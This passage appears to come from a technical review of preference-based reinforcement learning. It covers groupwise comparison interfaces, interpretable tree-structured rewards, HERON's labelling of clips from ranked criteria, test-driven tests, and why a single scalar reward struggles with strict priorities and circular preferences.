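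One reply is to get more out of each judgement. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built an interface that sorts clips by similarity and displays them as a circular chart. The rater selects two groups, removes any clips that don't belong, and says which group is better. If one group has eight clips and the other has five, the program turns this judgement into eight comparisons. Pairing every clip in one group with every clip in the other would produce 40, but when the researchers tried that, the agents often got stuck on mediocre behaviour.

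With this interface the Hopper learned a double backflip from 1,032 comparisons in 34 minutes. Teaching the Walker to do the splits took 616 comparisons and 40 minutes. These counts aren't directly comparable with the 900 comparisons for the 2017 backflip, because a person made each of those 900 separately.

Kompatscher and colleagues also asked ten people with experience of reinforcement learning to teach the Hopper to move forward. Each participant spent 21 minutes with the new interface and 21 minutes with ordinary pairs. They produced 86.7% more comparisons with the new interface, and 10.8% of those comparisons disagreed with the true reward, against 12.8% for ordinary pairs. Both figures are close to the 10% of random answers that Christiano and colleagues assumed, although a disagreement with the reward is not always a mistake.

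The effect on the robots was less certain. They earned an average reward of 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs, but with only ten participants the difference was not statistically significant. If the study used the standard Hopper reward, under which standing still earns about 1,000, most of these robots had not yet learned to hop well. Participants also found the new interface more mentally demanding.

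Better questions can also save effort. The method in *CRED* (2026) designs the situations in which people compare robot behaviour, so that their answers are more informative. In a navigation task, the rewards it learned had a median correlation of 0.78 with the intended reward, compared with 0.57 and 0.38 for two other methods. Participants also reported a lower mental workload.

A third way to save effort is to ask several questions about each pair. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) argue that it is often unclear which of two long clips is better overall. One robot might plate a piece of toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. The raters name their own criteria, such as speed or carefulness, and choose the better clip on each. A single reward model takes the name of a criterion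 as input and gives a separate score for each one.

On four real-robot tasks, this method beat the next-best one by an average of 38 percentage points. The gain over ordinary comparisons was less consistent in simulation. On a task that involved sorting objects into containers, the success rate was 84% with separate criteria and 79% with the same number of overall comparisons, a difference within the margin of error. Each label took about half as long to collect, because raters could answer several questions after watching the clips once. But the toast task produced 1,477 labels from 295 pairs, or about five per pair, so raters still spent longer on each pair.

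### Making a learned reward readable

A learned reward is usually a neural network with thousands of parameters or more, and nobody can read it the way a designer reads the Hopper formula. Hence, the safety objection is that people can't trust a learned reward in a car. Plotting the network's output while the agent acts partly answers this objection. OpenAI's plots for its Atari agents showed, for instance, that the Seaquest agent had learned to value oxygen. Torne and colleagues plotted their rewards for a robot setting a table. The reward learned from overall comparisons jumped near the end of the recording, when the robot hadn't completed any major part of the task. Such plots can reveal faults only in situations that someone has thought to record.

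A stronger answer is to learn a reward that people can read. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, replaced the neural network with a decision tree. Each branching point compares one measurement with a threshold, such as whether the distance to the goal is at least 1.16. The results lead to a leaf, which holds a single number, the reward. A tree with nine leaves can give only nine different rewards, and all the rules fit on a page.

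The method uses the comparisons to estimate a total score for each recorded attempt, then divides that score equally among the attempt's steps. The reward at a leaf is the average score of the steps that fall there. Suppose one attempt scores 10 over five steps and another scores −5 over five steps, or 2 and −1 per step. If a leaf contains three steps from the first attempt and one from the second, its reward is (3 × 2 − 1) / 4, or 1.25. The method adds branching points that improve the fit, then prunes the tree, with a penalty for every leaf it keeps.

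Bewley and Lecue tested this on four simple tasks with 600 to 620 comparisons each, which they estimated at about an hour of human time. With a scripted teacher, the agents matched ordinary training on two tasks and fell slightly short on the other two. With comparisons from 62 people, the agents did well at balancing a pendulum and landing a spacecraft but failed at driving a small car to a goal and at finding food in a maze.

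The researchers could see from the tree why the car failed. Its first rules sensibly rewarded being close to the goal. Lower down, the tree took reward away if the car strayed from a narrow corridor around its starting line, and could give a small reward for facing away from the goal. The car always started out facing right, so most of the successful recordings showed it driving straight ahead to a goal on that side. The method had therefore learned to reward staying in the corridor as if it were part of the task. Knowing this, the researchers could suggest varying the starting position or balancing the recordings.

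Readable rules also helped explain a failure with the spacecraft. In a separate test, one person rated the attempts during training, and the researchers froze the reward after 100 attempts. The tree gave a high reward for being near the ground at any speed, and the craft learned to crash. When the researchers spread the same number of comparisons over more attempts in a second run, the tree penalised descending too fast, and the craft landed softly.

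Readability can reduce performance somewhat. Bewley and colleagues compared trees with neural networks on three simulated flying tasks, using 1,000 scripted comparisons for each. The table shows how far the agents fell short of agents trained directly on the true reward, where 100% would be as bad as acting at random. A negative figure means the agent did better than one trained directly on the true reward.

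| Task | Neural network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Turning to fly in formation | 0% | 12% |
| Chasing another aircraft | −3% | 4% |
| Landing | 1.4% | 5% |

The figures are medians over ten runs. The trees had around 20 leaves. Neither kind of model performed much worse until more than about 20% of the answers were wrong.

For the chasing task, the researchers read through a 17-leaf tree. It had a rule against flying below an altitude of 50, which matched the true reward, and the aircraft broke that rule in only 8 of 500 flights. But the true reward also favoured staying at a distance of 20 from the other aircraft, and the shortest distance in any of the tree's rules was 43.3. A pilot who knew the right distance could spot this mismatch before the aircraft flew.

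The researchers could also trace a rule back to the judgements behind it. To explain the low reward for flying below 50, they found 49 comparisons between a flight that went that low and one that stayed at a safe height under otherwise similar conditions. The teacher had preferred the higher flight in all 49. Such an explanation would be very hard to get from a neural network. However, the teacher was a program, and the researchers left tests with real pilots for later.

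Besides trees, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists methods that turn an existing reward function into a more interpretable one. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), raters attach a reason, such as safety or smoothness, to each choice, and the reward model learns to predict both. The researchers add this learned reward to an ordinary task reward, so neither has to cover everything.

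A reward tree also brings back some of the work that learning was supposed to remove. It can branch only on measurements that people have chosen to supply, such as altitude or distance, although they no longer have to set the thresholds or the size of each reward.

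## The case for ranking the criteria and learning a reward from the ranking

An engineer may not know how much weight to give queue length at a traffic light but still be sure that it matters more than waiting time. Ranking the two doesn't require deciding how many seconds of waiting are as bad as one more car in the queue. Learning a reward from such a ranking is a middle way between writing the reward by hand and learning it from ratings. A person ranks the criteria, the ranking determines which of two clips is better, and a reward model learns from the resulting comparisons.

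Bukharin and colleagues argue that ranking criteria is usually easier than weighting them, and closer to how people choose. Someone deciding between two options tends to start with the most important factor and consider the next only if the first doesn't settle the matter. They didn't test this claim on people. The Hungry Thirsty study offers some indirect support, because most of its participants reasoned by ranking states even though they were asked to write numbers. Ranking clips also avoids some of the trouble those participants had with adding up rewards, since each measurement is already a total over the clip.

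### The instructions behind the 2017 ratings

The contractors who rated clips for Christiano and colleagues had written instructions that included a short guide to each task, and several of the guides were ranked lists. The Hopper guide puts movement to the right first and height second. It also defines the robot's centre as the joint closest to its pointed end, and ranks moving left below not moving at all. The guide for the two-legged Walker uses the same order. The guide for the Ant robot puts standing upright first and uses speed to the right to break ties.

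The Ant guide is also inconsistent. When neither robot is upright, one sentence favours the robot with the higher centre, and the next favours the one moving faster to the right. A rater can still make a judgement, but a programmer automating the guide would have to choose between the two rules.

Some guides included criteria that were not in the true reward. In the Reacher task, a robot arm has to keep a green dot close to a red one. Under the guide, being near for a while and far for a while is worse than staying at an intermediate distance. Suppose one arm keeps the dots 0 centimetres apart for half the clip and 10 for the other half, while another keeps them 5 apart throughout. Their average distances are equal, so they get the same score from a reward that falls in proportion to distance, as the true one did. A rater following the guide would prefer the second arm. A formula could express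 the same preference by penalising the square of the distance, which averages 50 for the first arm and 25 for the second.

The raters' instructions for Atari games were to play each game for five minutes, then pick the clip "in which better things happen". The guide marks some events in four of the seven games as "very bad", such as getting shot in BeamRider or jumping off the side in Qbert. In Pong, winning a point is "good" and losing one is just "bad". Raters should also ignore how many lives the agent has left. A clip that begins after the agent's death counts as average play, but one that shows the death is definitely bad.

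These written criteria probably affected the results. The Ant was the one robot task on which human comparisons clearly beat scripted ones, and the team attributes this to the guide's instruction to prefer upright robots. The true reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. In Seaquest, raters had read that running out of air was very bad, and OpenAI's plots showed that the agent had learned to value oxygen. Even the new behaviour of staying level with other cars in Enduro had its own written guide.

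The contractors' job in these experiments was therefore partly to apply criteria that other people had written. They may not have followed those criteria, but if a person can apply a ranked list, a program might be able to apply it too.

### Labelling clips from a ranked list

Bukharin and colleagues released such a program in 2023, revised the paper in 2024 and published it at a machine learning conference in 2025. They call the method HERON, for Hierarchical Preference-based Reinforcement Learning. The program adds up each measurement over each recorded clip. To compare clips A and B, it starts with the measurement that an expert has ranked first, z₁, and its tie margin, δ₁:

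- if z₁(A) is greater than z₁(B) + δ₁, A wins
- if z₁(B) is greater than z₁(A) + δ₁, B wins
- otherwise the clips tie, and the program moves on to z₂ and δ₂, or drops the pair if the list has run out

The table shows three invented clips from a traffic junction. Queue length comes first, waiting time second and the number of cars passing through third. Lower totals are better for the first two, so the program reverses their signs.

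| | Queue length | Waiting time | Cars through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie margin | 20 | 100 | 6 |
| Clip A | 90 | 500 | 30 |
| Clip B | 60 | 900 | 12 |
| Clip C | 75 | 350 | 28 |

Clip B's queue total is 30 lower than clip A's, which is more than the margin, so B wins. The program doesn't compare their waiting times, even though B's is much longer. Clips A and C differ by only 15 on queues, so they tie, and C wins because its waiting time is 150 lower. If C's waiting time had been 450, A and C would also have tied on waiting time and then on cars, where they differ by 2, and the program would have dropped the pair.

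The hand-written traffic reward has weights of −0.5 for queues, −0.5 for waiting and 1 for cars. If the other three terms are equal, it scores clip A at −265 and clip B at −468, which puts A first, while the ranking puts B first. An engineer who disagrees with the ranking has learned that queue length shouldn't have strict priority over the other criteria.

The program then fits a reward model to the labels. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss from the 2017 experiments but leaves out the allowance those experiments made for random answers. The agent can train on the fitted reward with any standard algorithm.

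A label records which clip won but not by how much. Clip B's win over clip A would get the same label if its queue total were 80 lower instead of 30. This discards information, but it also makes the labels robust to changes of scale. If rush hour doubles every queue total, it also doubles the standard deviation, which Bukharin and colleagues use as the tie margin. Once the program recalculates the margin, every comparison gives the same result as before. In a weighted sum, by contrast, doubling the queue totals has the same effect as doubling their weight.

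The tie margin determines how many pairs each criterion decides. If a measurement follows a bell curve, two randomly chosen clips differ by more than one standard deviation about 48% of the time. With a margin of that size, the top criterion would decide roughly half the pairs, and the second about a quarter if the two measurements are unrelated. In the traffic experiment, the decisions were spread fairly evenly across the levels, which the researchers take as support for their choice of margin. But an engineer who put queue length first might be surprised by how many pairs the lower criteria decided. Margins can also produce circular labels, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

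In the researchers' test, margins from zero to two standard deviations worked well. With a margin of zero, a lower-ranked criterion counts only when two clips tie exactly. If that worked as well as a wide margin, the lower-ranked criteria may not have added much.

Like a model fitted to human ratings, this reward model can go out of date. In one run, its accuracy dropped sharply when the clips began coming from a trained agent instead of one acting at random. HERON therefore repeats the labelling and fitting in rounds. No one has to watch the new clips, so extra rounds take only computing time.

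### Results at four junctions

The main control experiment used a simulated grid of four junctions, with an agent at each one choosing what its lights should do every second. Cars entered each incoming lane at 700 per hour. Bukharin and colleagues compared HERON with agents trained on the six-term traffic reward itself, and with agents trained on a weighted sum whose weights followed the ranking. The weighted sum put all the signals on a common scale, then gave the top signal a weight of β, the next β², then β³ and so on. With β at 0.5, the first three weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The team tried ten values of β. They also tested a method that trains a separate policy for each signal and combines the policies' choices.

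HERON scored higher than all of them on the six-term traffic reward, with a p-value below 0.005, so a gap this large would be very unlikely if the methods were equally good. HERON's agents therefore earned more of that reward than agents trained on it directly, just as some robots in 2017 did slightly better with a learned reward than with the true one. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that a large change in one signal can get lost in a weighted sum but still show up in the ranking.

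In another test, the researchers always ranked cars passing through first and ranked queue length, waiting time or delay second. The agents did much better on whichever signal was moved up to second place. When waiting time was low on the list, results on the six-term reward became unstable, because the lights could leave a few cars waiting for a very long time. The researchers think a designer can easily correct this, but the designer would have to notice the problem and try another ranking, much as they would with weights.

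To test robustness, the team changed the speed limit halfway through training, from 35 miles per hour to 25, 30, 40 or 45. HERON still reached a high reward. Agents trained on a weighted sum were sensitive to the change when they used the learning rate that had worked best before it. A much lower learning rate made them more stable, but they learned slowly and reached a worse reward.

HERON also needed less tuning. An automatic search could find good weights for a weighted sum, but it took 5 to 15 times as many attempts. HERON kept its advantage over hand-set weights even when the researchers knew only which three signals belonged at the top and had to find the best of six possible orders. Each HERON training run took about 25% longer than one with a written reward, so on these figures the automatic search would still take 4 to 12 times as long overall.

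### Robots without a clear ranking

The researchers then tried four simulated robot tasks whose criteria have no obvious order. The Half-Cheetah had two signals, progress and power use, and the Hopper had those two plus a bonus for staying upright. The table gives the true reward each method earned, with the variation between runs in brackets.

| Task | Trained on the true reward | Weighted sum | HERON |
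|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.99 (0.00) | 0.88 (0.02) | 1.00 (0.01) |
| Hopper | 0.86 (0.01) | 0.72 (0.05) | 0.78 (0.04) |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.94 (0.10) | 0.61 (0.04) | 0.62 (0.04) |
| Pendulum | 1.00 (0.01) | 0.99 (0.00) | 1.00 (0.00) |

HERON clearly beats the weighted sum only on the Ant. On the Hopper, the gap is about the size of the variation, and on the other two tasks there is almost no gap. On the Half-Cheetah, HERON earned about two thirds of what training on the true reward did. A ranking of progress and power use doesn't specify how much power a given amount of progress is worth, and the agent may have needed that information. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 version that HERON can't always match the true reward on these tasks.

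A ranking is easier to justify when one criterion is the goal and the others are only hints. Bukharin and colleagues give the example of training a language model to write programs, where passing the tests comes first, then the type of error, then similarity to an expert's solution. Given 50 attempts at each of 5,000 problems, the model trained with HERON solved 10.19%, compared with 9.81% for one trained on a hand-written reward. But the researchers also multiplied the learned reward by α for a program that produced an error, α² for one that failed a test and α³ for one that passed them all. They still had to tune α, and tried values of 1, 2 and 3.

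### Does the ranking match what people prefer?

The experiments barely compare HERON with human raters. Bukharin and colleagues made this comparison only on the pendulum task, and they simulated the human answers with a program that used the true reward. HERON did as well as this simulated feedback, though the researchers warn that it might not do so elsewhere. They accept that people can provide more information than a fixed list of measurements, but object that ratings are expensive and that good instructions for raters are hard to write. However, an expert who can't explain to a rater how to compare clips may also struggle to rank the criteria.

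Another weakness is that the researchers scored the main result of the traffic experiment with a weighted sum, although the experiment was meant to avoid arbitrary weights. A designer who already had the right weights would have less need for a ranking, and if the weights are wrong, a high score is weak evidence that the lights did what people wanted. The test in which the researchers moved signals up the list is more convincing because it measured each signal separately.

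Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) have since compared a written ranking of driving rules with human preferences. In *ScenicRules*, they wrote 19 measurable rules for cars, covering everything from collisions to comfort. They found more than 10³⁵ possible ways to order the rules, so they sorted them into groups and ranked the groups. Rules that directly affect people's safety came first, followed by rules on keeping to the road and the correct side of it, making traffic safer and smoother, driving predictably, and taking precautions against future risks. They tested this order on 92 traffic scenes from an existing data set, in which people had compared possible paths for the car. They left progress and comfort out of the test because the data set couldn't support them.

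The ranking matched people's preferred path 80.9% of the time. Two models trained on the human comparisons scored 82.3% and 79.1%. The typical annotator agreed with the group's overall preference about 84% of the time, so the ranking, which was written without using the data, came close to the accuracy of a typical annotator.

Some of the ranking's mistakes came from using one order for every scene. In one scene, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The ranking placed swerving to give them more room above holding course, but most people preferred holding course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. When Chang and colleagues allowed each scene its own order, with the most serious safety rules always on top, agreement rose from 81% to 86%. They appear to have tuned the orders on the same comparisons they used for scoring, so the real gain may be smaller.

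The results also depend on how each rule measures its criterion. When Chang and colleagues checked whether only the car's centre, rather than its whole body, was on the correct side of the road, the preferred path changed in 69 pairs and agreement fell to 79%. A designer who ranks the criteria still has to choose how to measure them. Chang and colleagues built their rules to evaluate driving programs and did not train a reward on them. Their result shows that a ranked list can reproduce most human comparisons in these scenes, but not how a car would drive after learning from labels produced by that list.

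### Thresholds in place of a ranking

HERON works only if the criteria have a real order of importance. For criteria that matter equally, Bukharin and colleagues suggest swapping their order at random, but they leave this for future work. If one clip is better on the first of two criteria and another clip is better on the second, swapping the criteria half the time would make each clip the preferred one equally often. The Bradley-Terry fit would then pull their rewards together.

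Yu, Wu and Ke (2025), in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, don't ask the designer for a ranking at all. The designer writes pass-fail tests for a whole clip, such as "torso height above 1.2", and supplies a measurement for each criterion. A program then compares two clips as follows:

1. If both clips pass every test, they tie.
2. Otherwise, the clip that passes more tests wins.
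3. If they pass the same number, the program goes through the tests from hardest to easiest, judging difficulty by how often past clips have passed. The first test that only one clip passes decides.
4. If the clips pass exactly the same tests, the program compares the measurements, starting with the one that training has improved least.

A network learns a total score for each clip from these labels, and a second network divides the score among the clip's steps. Unlike HERON, the method keeps ties, so it labels two clips as equal when both are good enough on every criterion.

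The researchers tested it on a standard task in which the simulated Walker has to run. The targets are an uprightness of at least 0.9, a torso height above 1.2 and a speed of 8. The usual hand-written reward is

reward = (3 × height score + uprightness score) / 4 × (5 × speed score + 1) / 6

Robots trained on this formula averaged 0.97 for uprightness, 1.12 for height and 6.80 for speed. Those trained with one version of the new method averaged 0.94, 1.30 and 6.78. The robots trained on the formula run with their torsos too low, and the formula lets them benefit from this. If a robot's speed score is 0.8 and its other scores are 1, adding about 0.08 to its speed score offsets a loss of 0.1 on height. Under the tests, a clip with the second set of averages passes two and a clip with the first set passes one, so the second ranks higher despite being slightly slower.

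Adding a test is sometimes enough to produce a new behaviour. When the team added a test for maximum torso height, the Walker learned to run in repeated jumps, pulling its legs in while in the air.

The improvement in height is large compared with the variation between trials. But Yu and colleagues built their tests from the same components as the existing reward, so they already knew what to measure. When they switched to another common training algorithm, their method fell well short of the hand-written reward on some tasks. They also describe the order of comparison as a heuristic that needs a stronger theoretical basis.

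Counting passed tests treats them all as equally important, which is a more serious problem for safety. Suppose a driving task has tests for avoiding collisions, arriving on time and driving smoothly. A car that hits a cyclist but arrives smoothly and on time passes two, while one that drives safely but is late and jerky passes one. The program would rank the first car higher. Putting the hardest test first doesn't fix this, because the most important test may be one that most clips pass. The method suits tasks where every criterion must reach an acceptable level, but it would need HERON's human ranking wherever one failure is much worse than another.

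### When rough weights are enough

Other recent work suggests that a designer may not always need a strict order. *MAPL* (2026), which trains walking robots, prompts an AI model to compare clips on one criterion at a time and combines the results using rough weights. The model's rankings were 88% accurate for speed, 76% for stability and 98% for smoothness. Accuracy was 63% when a single prompt covered all the criteria and asked for an overall ranking. These figures aren't directly comparable, because an overall ranking is harder and includes the trade-offs between criteria. The exact weights made little difference to the final behaviour as long as the more influential criteria had larger ones, so in effect the designer only had to rank the criteria.

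Rough weights work less well when the size of the measurements keeps changing. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) compares fixed weights with a strict priority order for steering robots that have already been trained. In two object-handling tasks, the measurements stayed on similar scales, and a fixed weight could keep the priorities in order, but only within a narrow range that shifted when the researchers changed the strength of the steering. In a navigation task, the scales varied from one episode to the next, and no single weight worked for all of them. In a simple example with walls to avoid, a lawn to keep off and a path to keep short, only 5 of 20 weighted sums avoided every wall.

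That method applies the order while the robot is acting. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) does something similar for self-driving cars by ruling out actions that fail on a higher priority before considering lower ones. HERON uses the order only to label clips, and the agent still trains on a single number.

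## Whether one reward number can carry priorities and tiebreakers

A single summed reward can express some ranked lists better than others, depending on what they contain. The 2017 rating instructions included first priorities, tiebreakers, events marked "very bad" and a preference for keeping a steady distance, and each would have to be represented differently in the sum.

### How large a weight a strict priority needs

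The Hopper guide puts progress first and uses height to break ties. Suppose a clip's average height can vary by 1 metre, and the smallest gain in progress that should count is 1 centimetre. In the weighted sum

reward = w × progress + average height

one centimetre of progress has to outweigh the whole range of heights, so w × 0.01 must be more than 1, and w must be more than 100. With w at 101, a clip that is 1 centimetre ahead wins by at least 0.01 points, even if the other robot hops a full metre higher. Below 1 centimetre, height can decide. The sum therefore has something like a tie margin built in.

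The drawback is that the agent can barely detect the reward for height. Suppose progress typically varies by half a metre from clip to clip, which is about 50 points, and a new way of hopping adds 10 centimetres of height, which is 0.1 points. To measure that gain to within about 0.05 points, the training algorithm would have to average about 2 million clips of each way of hopping. With w at 1, it would need about 230. The problem eases once the robot hops consistently: if its progress varies by only 1 centimetre and its height by 20 centimetres, about 850 clips are enough. But a learned reward also has errors. If progress ranges over 3 metres, an error of 0.1% of that range is 0.3 points, the same as the reward for 30 centimetres of height.

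When every criterion is a whole number with a known maximum, a weighted sum can express any number of priorities exactly. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard construction. For three costs that each run from 0 to 99, the weights are 10,000, 100 and 1. Costs of 3, 17 and 42 add up to 31,742, and the option with the lowest total is chosen. Each cost fills its own two digits of the total, so a difference in a higher-priority cost always outweighs any differences in the lower ones. With six such costs, the top weight is 10 billion. The 32-bit numbers common in machine learning hold only about seven digits, so rounding would erase the lowest-priority criteria.

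Such a formula is easy to get wrong. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains a language model to write research ideas, uses a checklist of five primary and four secondary items. The published formula counts only the primary items if an idea meets at least four of them, and otherwise counts all nine. An idea that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones therefore scores 7, while an idea that meets all nine scores 5. Giving 5 points for each primary item and 1 for each secondary item would keep the intended priority, because the secondary items could add up to at most 4.

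Designers often use weights that are much closer together. In the weighted sums that Bukharin and colleagues compared with HERON, each weight was at most ten times the next largest.

### Penalties for "very bad" events

To reflect an instruction that getting shot is "very bad", the reward needs a penalty larger than everything the agent could gain in the same clip. If a clip has room for five enemy ships worth 1 point each, a penalty of 6 is enough, because the best clip in which the agent gets shot scores −1 and the worst clip in which it doesn't scores 0.

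But the agent plays whole games. In a game as long as 60 clips it could shoot up to 300 ships, and with a penalty of 6, getting shot increases its total reward whenever that lets it shoot at least seven more ships. To rule that out, the penalty would have to be more than 300. Ratings of short clips don't show that the penalty needs to be this large, because a penalty of 6 already ranks every pair of clips correctly. A reward model can therefore match every rating and still penalise getting shot too little over a full game.

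A very large penalty also shrinks every other reward if researchers rescale the learned reward to a constant standard deviation, as they did in 2017. If the agent takes a 301-point penalty on one step in a hundred, the standard deviation is about 30 points, so an enemy ship worth one point is worth only a thirtieth of a standard deviation after rescaling.

With any finite penalty, even 301, the agent will risk getting shot for some gain if the chance is small enough. At 301, an extra 1% chance of getting shot lowers its expected score by 3.01 points, so it would accept that risk in exchange for four ships. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* examines what happens if someone rejects every such trade, so that they prefer any safe plan to any plan with even a tiny chance of disaster. This preference violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. Under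 this axiom, if one outcome is best, another worst and a third in between, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the third.

Suppose a car can arrive early, arrive late or have a fatal crash. If a crash is infinitely bad, a plan to arrive early is better than arriving late if it carries no chance of a crash and worse if it carries any, so no crash probability makes the two equally good. The paper proves that preferences of this kind, if they meet the theory's other axioms, need a reward with two parts. The agent compares plans first by their chance of disaster, and by ordinary reward only if those chances are equal.

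Taken literally, this rule would forbid all driving, since every trip carries some risk. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* acknowledges that such rewards suit only goals that people refuse to trade off, which may be less common in practice.

### A preference for a steady distance

A reward that penalises squared distance can express the Reacher guide's preference for a steady middle distance, but it also changes other comparisons. An arm at distances of 0 and then 3 has a smaller total distance than one that stays at 2 (3 against 4), but it scores worse because its squared total is larger (9 against 8). A gentler penalty, such as the distance plus a tenth of its square, ranks the first arm higher (3.9 against 4.8) and still favours an arm that stays at 1 over one that is at 0 and then 2 (2.2 against 2.4). The guide doesn't specify how much extra distance to accept for steadiness, so whoever writes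 the formula has to decide.

A general result explains why a curve can't affect ties alone. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if two reward functions rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions in the same order, their totals can differ only by a constant and a change of scale. The proof covers discount factors of 0.5 or more, which includes nearly all practical cases.

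The same theorem limits which attitudes to risk a reward can express. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that always earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious person may prefer the certain 5. Taking the square root of each total would express that caution, since the certain 5 becomes 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66. But per-step rewards can't in general add up to the square root of a total, because the value of the next point would depend on how many points the agent already has. A designer can avoid this problem in some environments, for instance by including the running total in the state. A curve applied to each step, as in the Reacher example, doesn't have this problem.

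### Tie margins and circular preferences

No single score can reproduce a strict priority order when measurements can take any value on a continuous scale. Razzaq and colleagues prove this for robot planning, and the standard argument is by contradiction. Suppose a score ranked clips by progress first and used height only to break ties. For each possible amount of progress, take one clip with a height of 1 and another with a height of 2. The second clip must score higher, which leaves a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different amounts of progress can't overlap, because any extra progress must outweigh any height. Every gap contains a fraction, so each amount of progress would have its own fraction. This is impossible, because a continuous line has more points than there are fractions.

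Because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, the whole-number construction still works on them in principle, though it needs enormous weights. The limits on ranking policies matter more for training. Skalse and Abate show that if a single reward ranks all policies in the same order as a rule based on several criteria, then some weighted sum of those criteria does too. A strict priority order has no such weighted sum, and therefore no such reward, unless the lower criteria are redundant, for example because they never vary or always agree with the top criterion.

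A single reward can still make any policy the best one, as long as the policy always takes the same action in the same state. The reward gives 1 for that action and 0 for any other. But a designer who could write that reward would already know the best policy. Skalse and Abate also point out that training on complex tasks rarely finds the best policy, so a reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* concedes that a simpler single reward may be enough when the designer knows the environment and it doesn't change.

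Continuous measurements cause trouble for the priority order itself, too. As Razzaq and colleagues note, two robot movements almost never have exactly the same cost, so the first criterion settles practically every comparison and the tiebreaker has no effect. A tie margin solves this problem but can make the preferences circular. Suppose the margin on progress is 1 and three clips have these measurements:

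| Clip | Progress | Height |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0.6 | 2 |
| C | 1.2 | 1 |

A and B tie on progress, so A wins on height. B beats C in the same way. But C is 1.2 ahead of A on progress, which is more than the margin, so C beats A.

No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. If the data contain each comparison equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three clips the same reward, with a loss of 0.69 per comparison. Raising one clip's reward lowers the loss on one comparison but raises it at least as much on another. Scores of 1, 0 and −1, for example, raise the total loss from 2.08 to 2.75. A and C therefore get the same reward, although one robot moved and the other didn't.

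When some pairs appear more often than others, the fitted order depends on which pairs those are. If the comparison between A and C appears twice as often as the other two, C ranks highest and A lowest, with gaps of about 0.42 between neighbours. If the other two comparisons each appear twice as often as that one, A ranks highest and C lowest, with gaps of about 0.53. The written list and the clips are the same in both cases, and only how often the program paired them differs.

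Rounding progress to the nearest whole number avoids the circle. A then has 0 and both B and C have 1, so the reward 10 × rounded progress + height is 3 for A, 12 for B and 11 for C, which is a consistent ranking. But rounding treats clips at 0.49 and 0.51 as a full unit apart. It also has to be applied to the clip's total progress, which a reward model that adds up separate outputs for each step can't generally do.

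Another option is to measure the margin from the best clip available. C has the most progress, B is within the margin and A isn't, so B wins on height. If C is removed, however, A comes within the margin of B and wins, so the choice between A and B depends on a clip that wouldn't have won. Razzaq and colleagues show that with three or more criteria this method can also choose a plan far from the one the strict order would choose. Suppose the margins are 1 and two plans have costs of (0, 5, 1) and (0.9, 0, 100). They tie on the first cost, and the second plan wins on the second cost despite its third cost of 100. The strict order would choose the first plan, whose third cost is 1.

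### What a preference label leaves out

Even when preferences don't form a circle, labels lose information about the priorities because they don't record the size of a win or which criterion decided it. A clip that wins by 3 metres of progress gets the same label as one that ties on progress and wins by 10 centimetres of height, so a given gap in reward produces the same Bradley-Terry loss for both pairs.

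The fit can recover the priorities only from pairs in which the criteria disagree, and sometimes no weighted sum with positive weights is consistent with all of those pairs. Suppose progress has weight a and height has weight b, and a difference in progress of less than 1 counts as a tie, which height then breaks. In one pair, the winner is 1.1 ahead on progress and 2 behind on height, so 1.1a must be more than 2b, and a must be more than 1.8 times b. In another, the winner is 0.9 behind on progress and 0.1 ahead on height, so 0.1b must be more than 0.9a, and b must be more than 9 times a. The fit has to compromise, and the resulting ratio of a to b depends on how many pairs of each kind are in the data.

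A neural network can do better than a weighted sum in some of these cases, because it can weight height differently at different speeds, but it can't fit circular preferences. A labelling program could easily record which criterion decided each pair, but the usual loss doesn't use that information.

### Learning several rewards in order

Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, fit several reward functions to the comparisons and keep them in order of priority. Their method, LORI, also learns a tie margin for each. For reward function i, the chance that A wins clearly is

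P(A wins on i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ × (rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B) − εᵢ)))

Here rᵢ is the reward, εᵢ is the tie margin and αᵢ sets how consistent the judgements are. The chance that B wins has the same form with A and B swapped, and what remains is the chance of a tie. The full model is

P(A over B) = P(A wins on 1) + P(tie on 1) × P(A wins on 2) + …

and each further term requires a tie on every reward before it. With one reward function and no margin, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

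LORI's formula for a single criterion treats a tie as an outcome with its own probability. With the half-labels used in the 2017 experiments, a gap of 1 between two tied clips raises the loss by 0.12. With LORI's formula, when α is 1 and the margin is 3, the same gap raises the loss by only 0.05. A tie is therefore evidence that the gap is small, but it doesn't imply that the gap is zero.

The model can also reproduce circular preferences. For the three clips above, with a margin of 1 on progress, no margin on height and α at 10, it gives A a 98% chance of beating B, B a 98% chance of beating C, and C an 88% chance of beating A. The paper gives another circular example, in which every winning chance is supposed to be above 50%. Under the printed formula, two of the three chances are only 48.3%, because some of the probability goes to complete ties. Splitting those ties at random, as the researchers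 did in their experiments, raises both to 53.1%.

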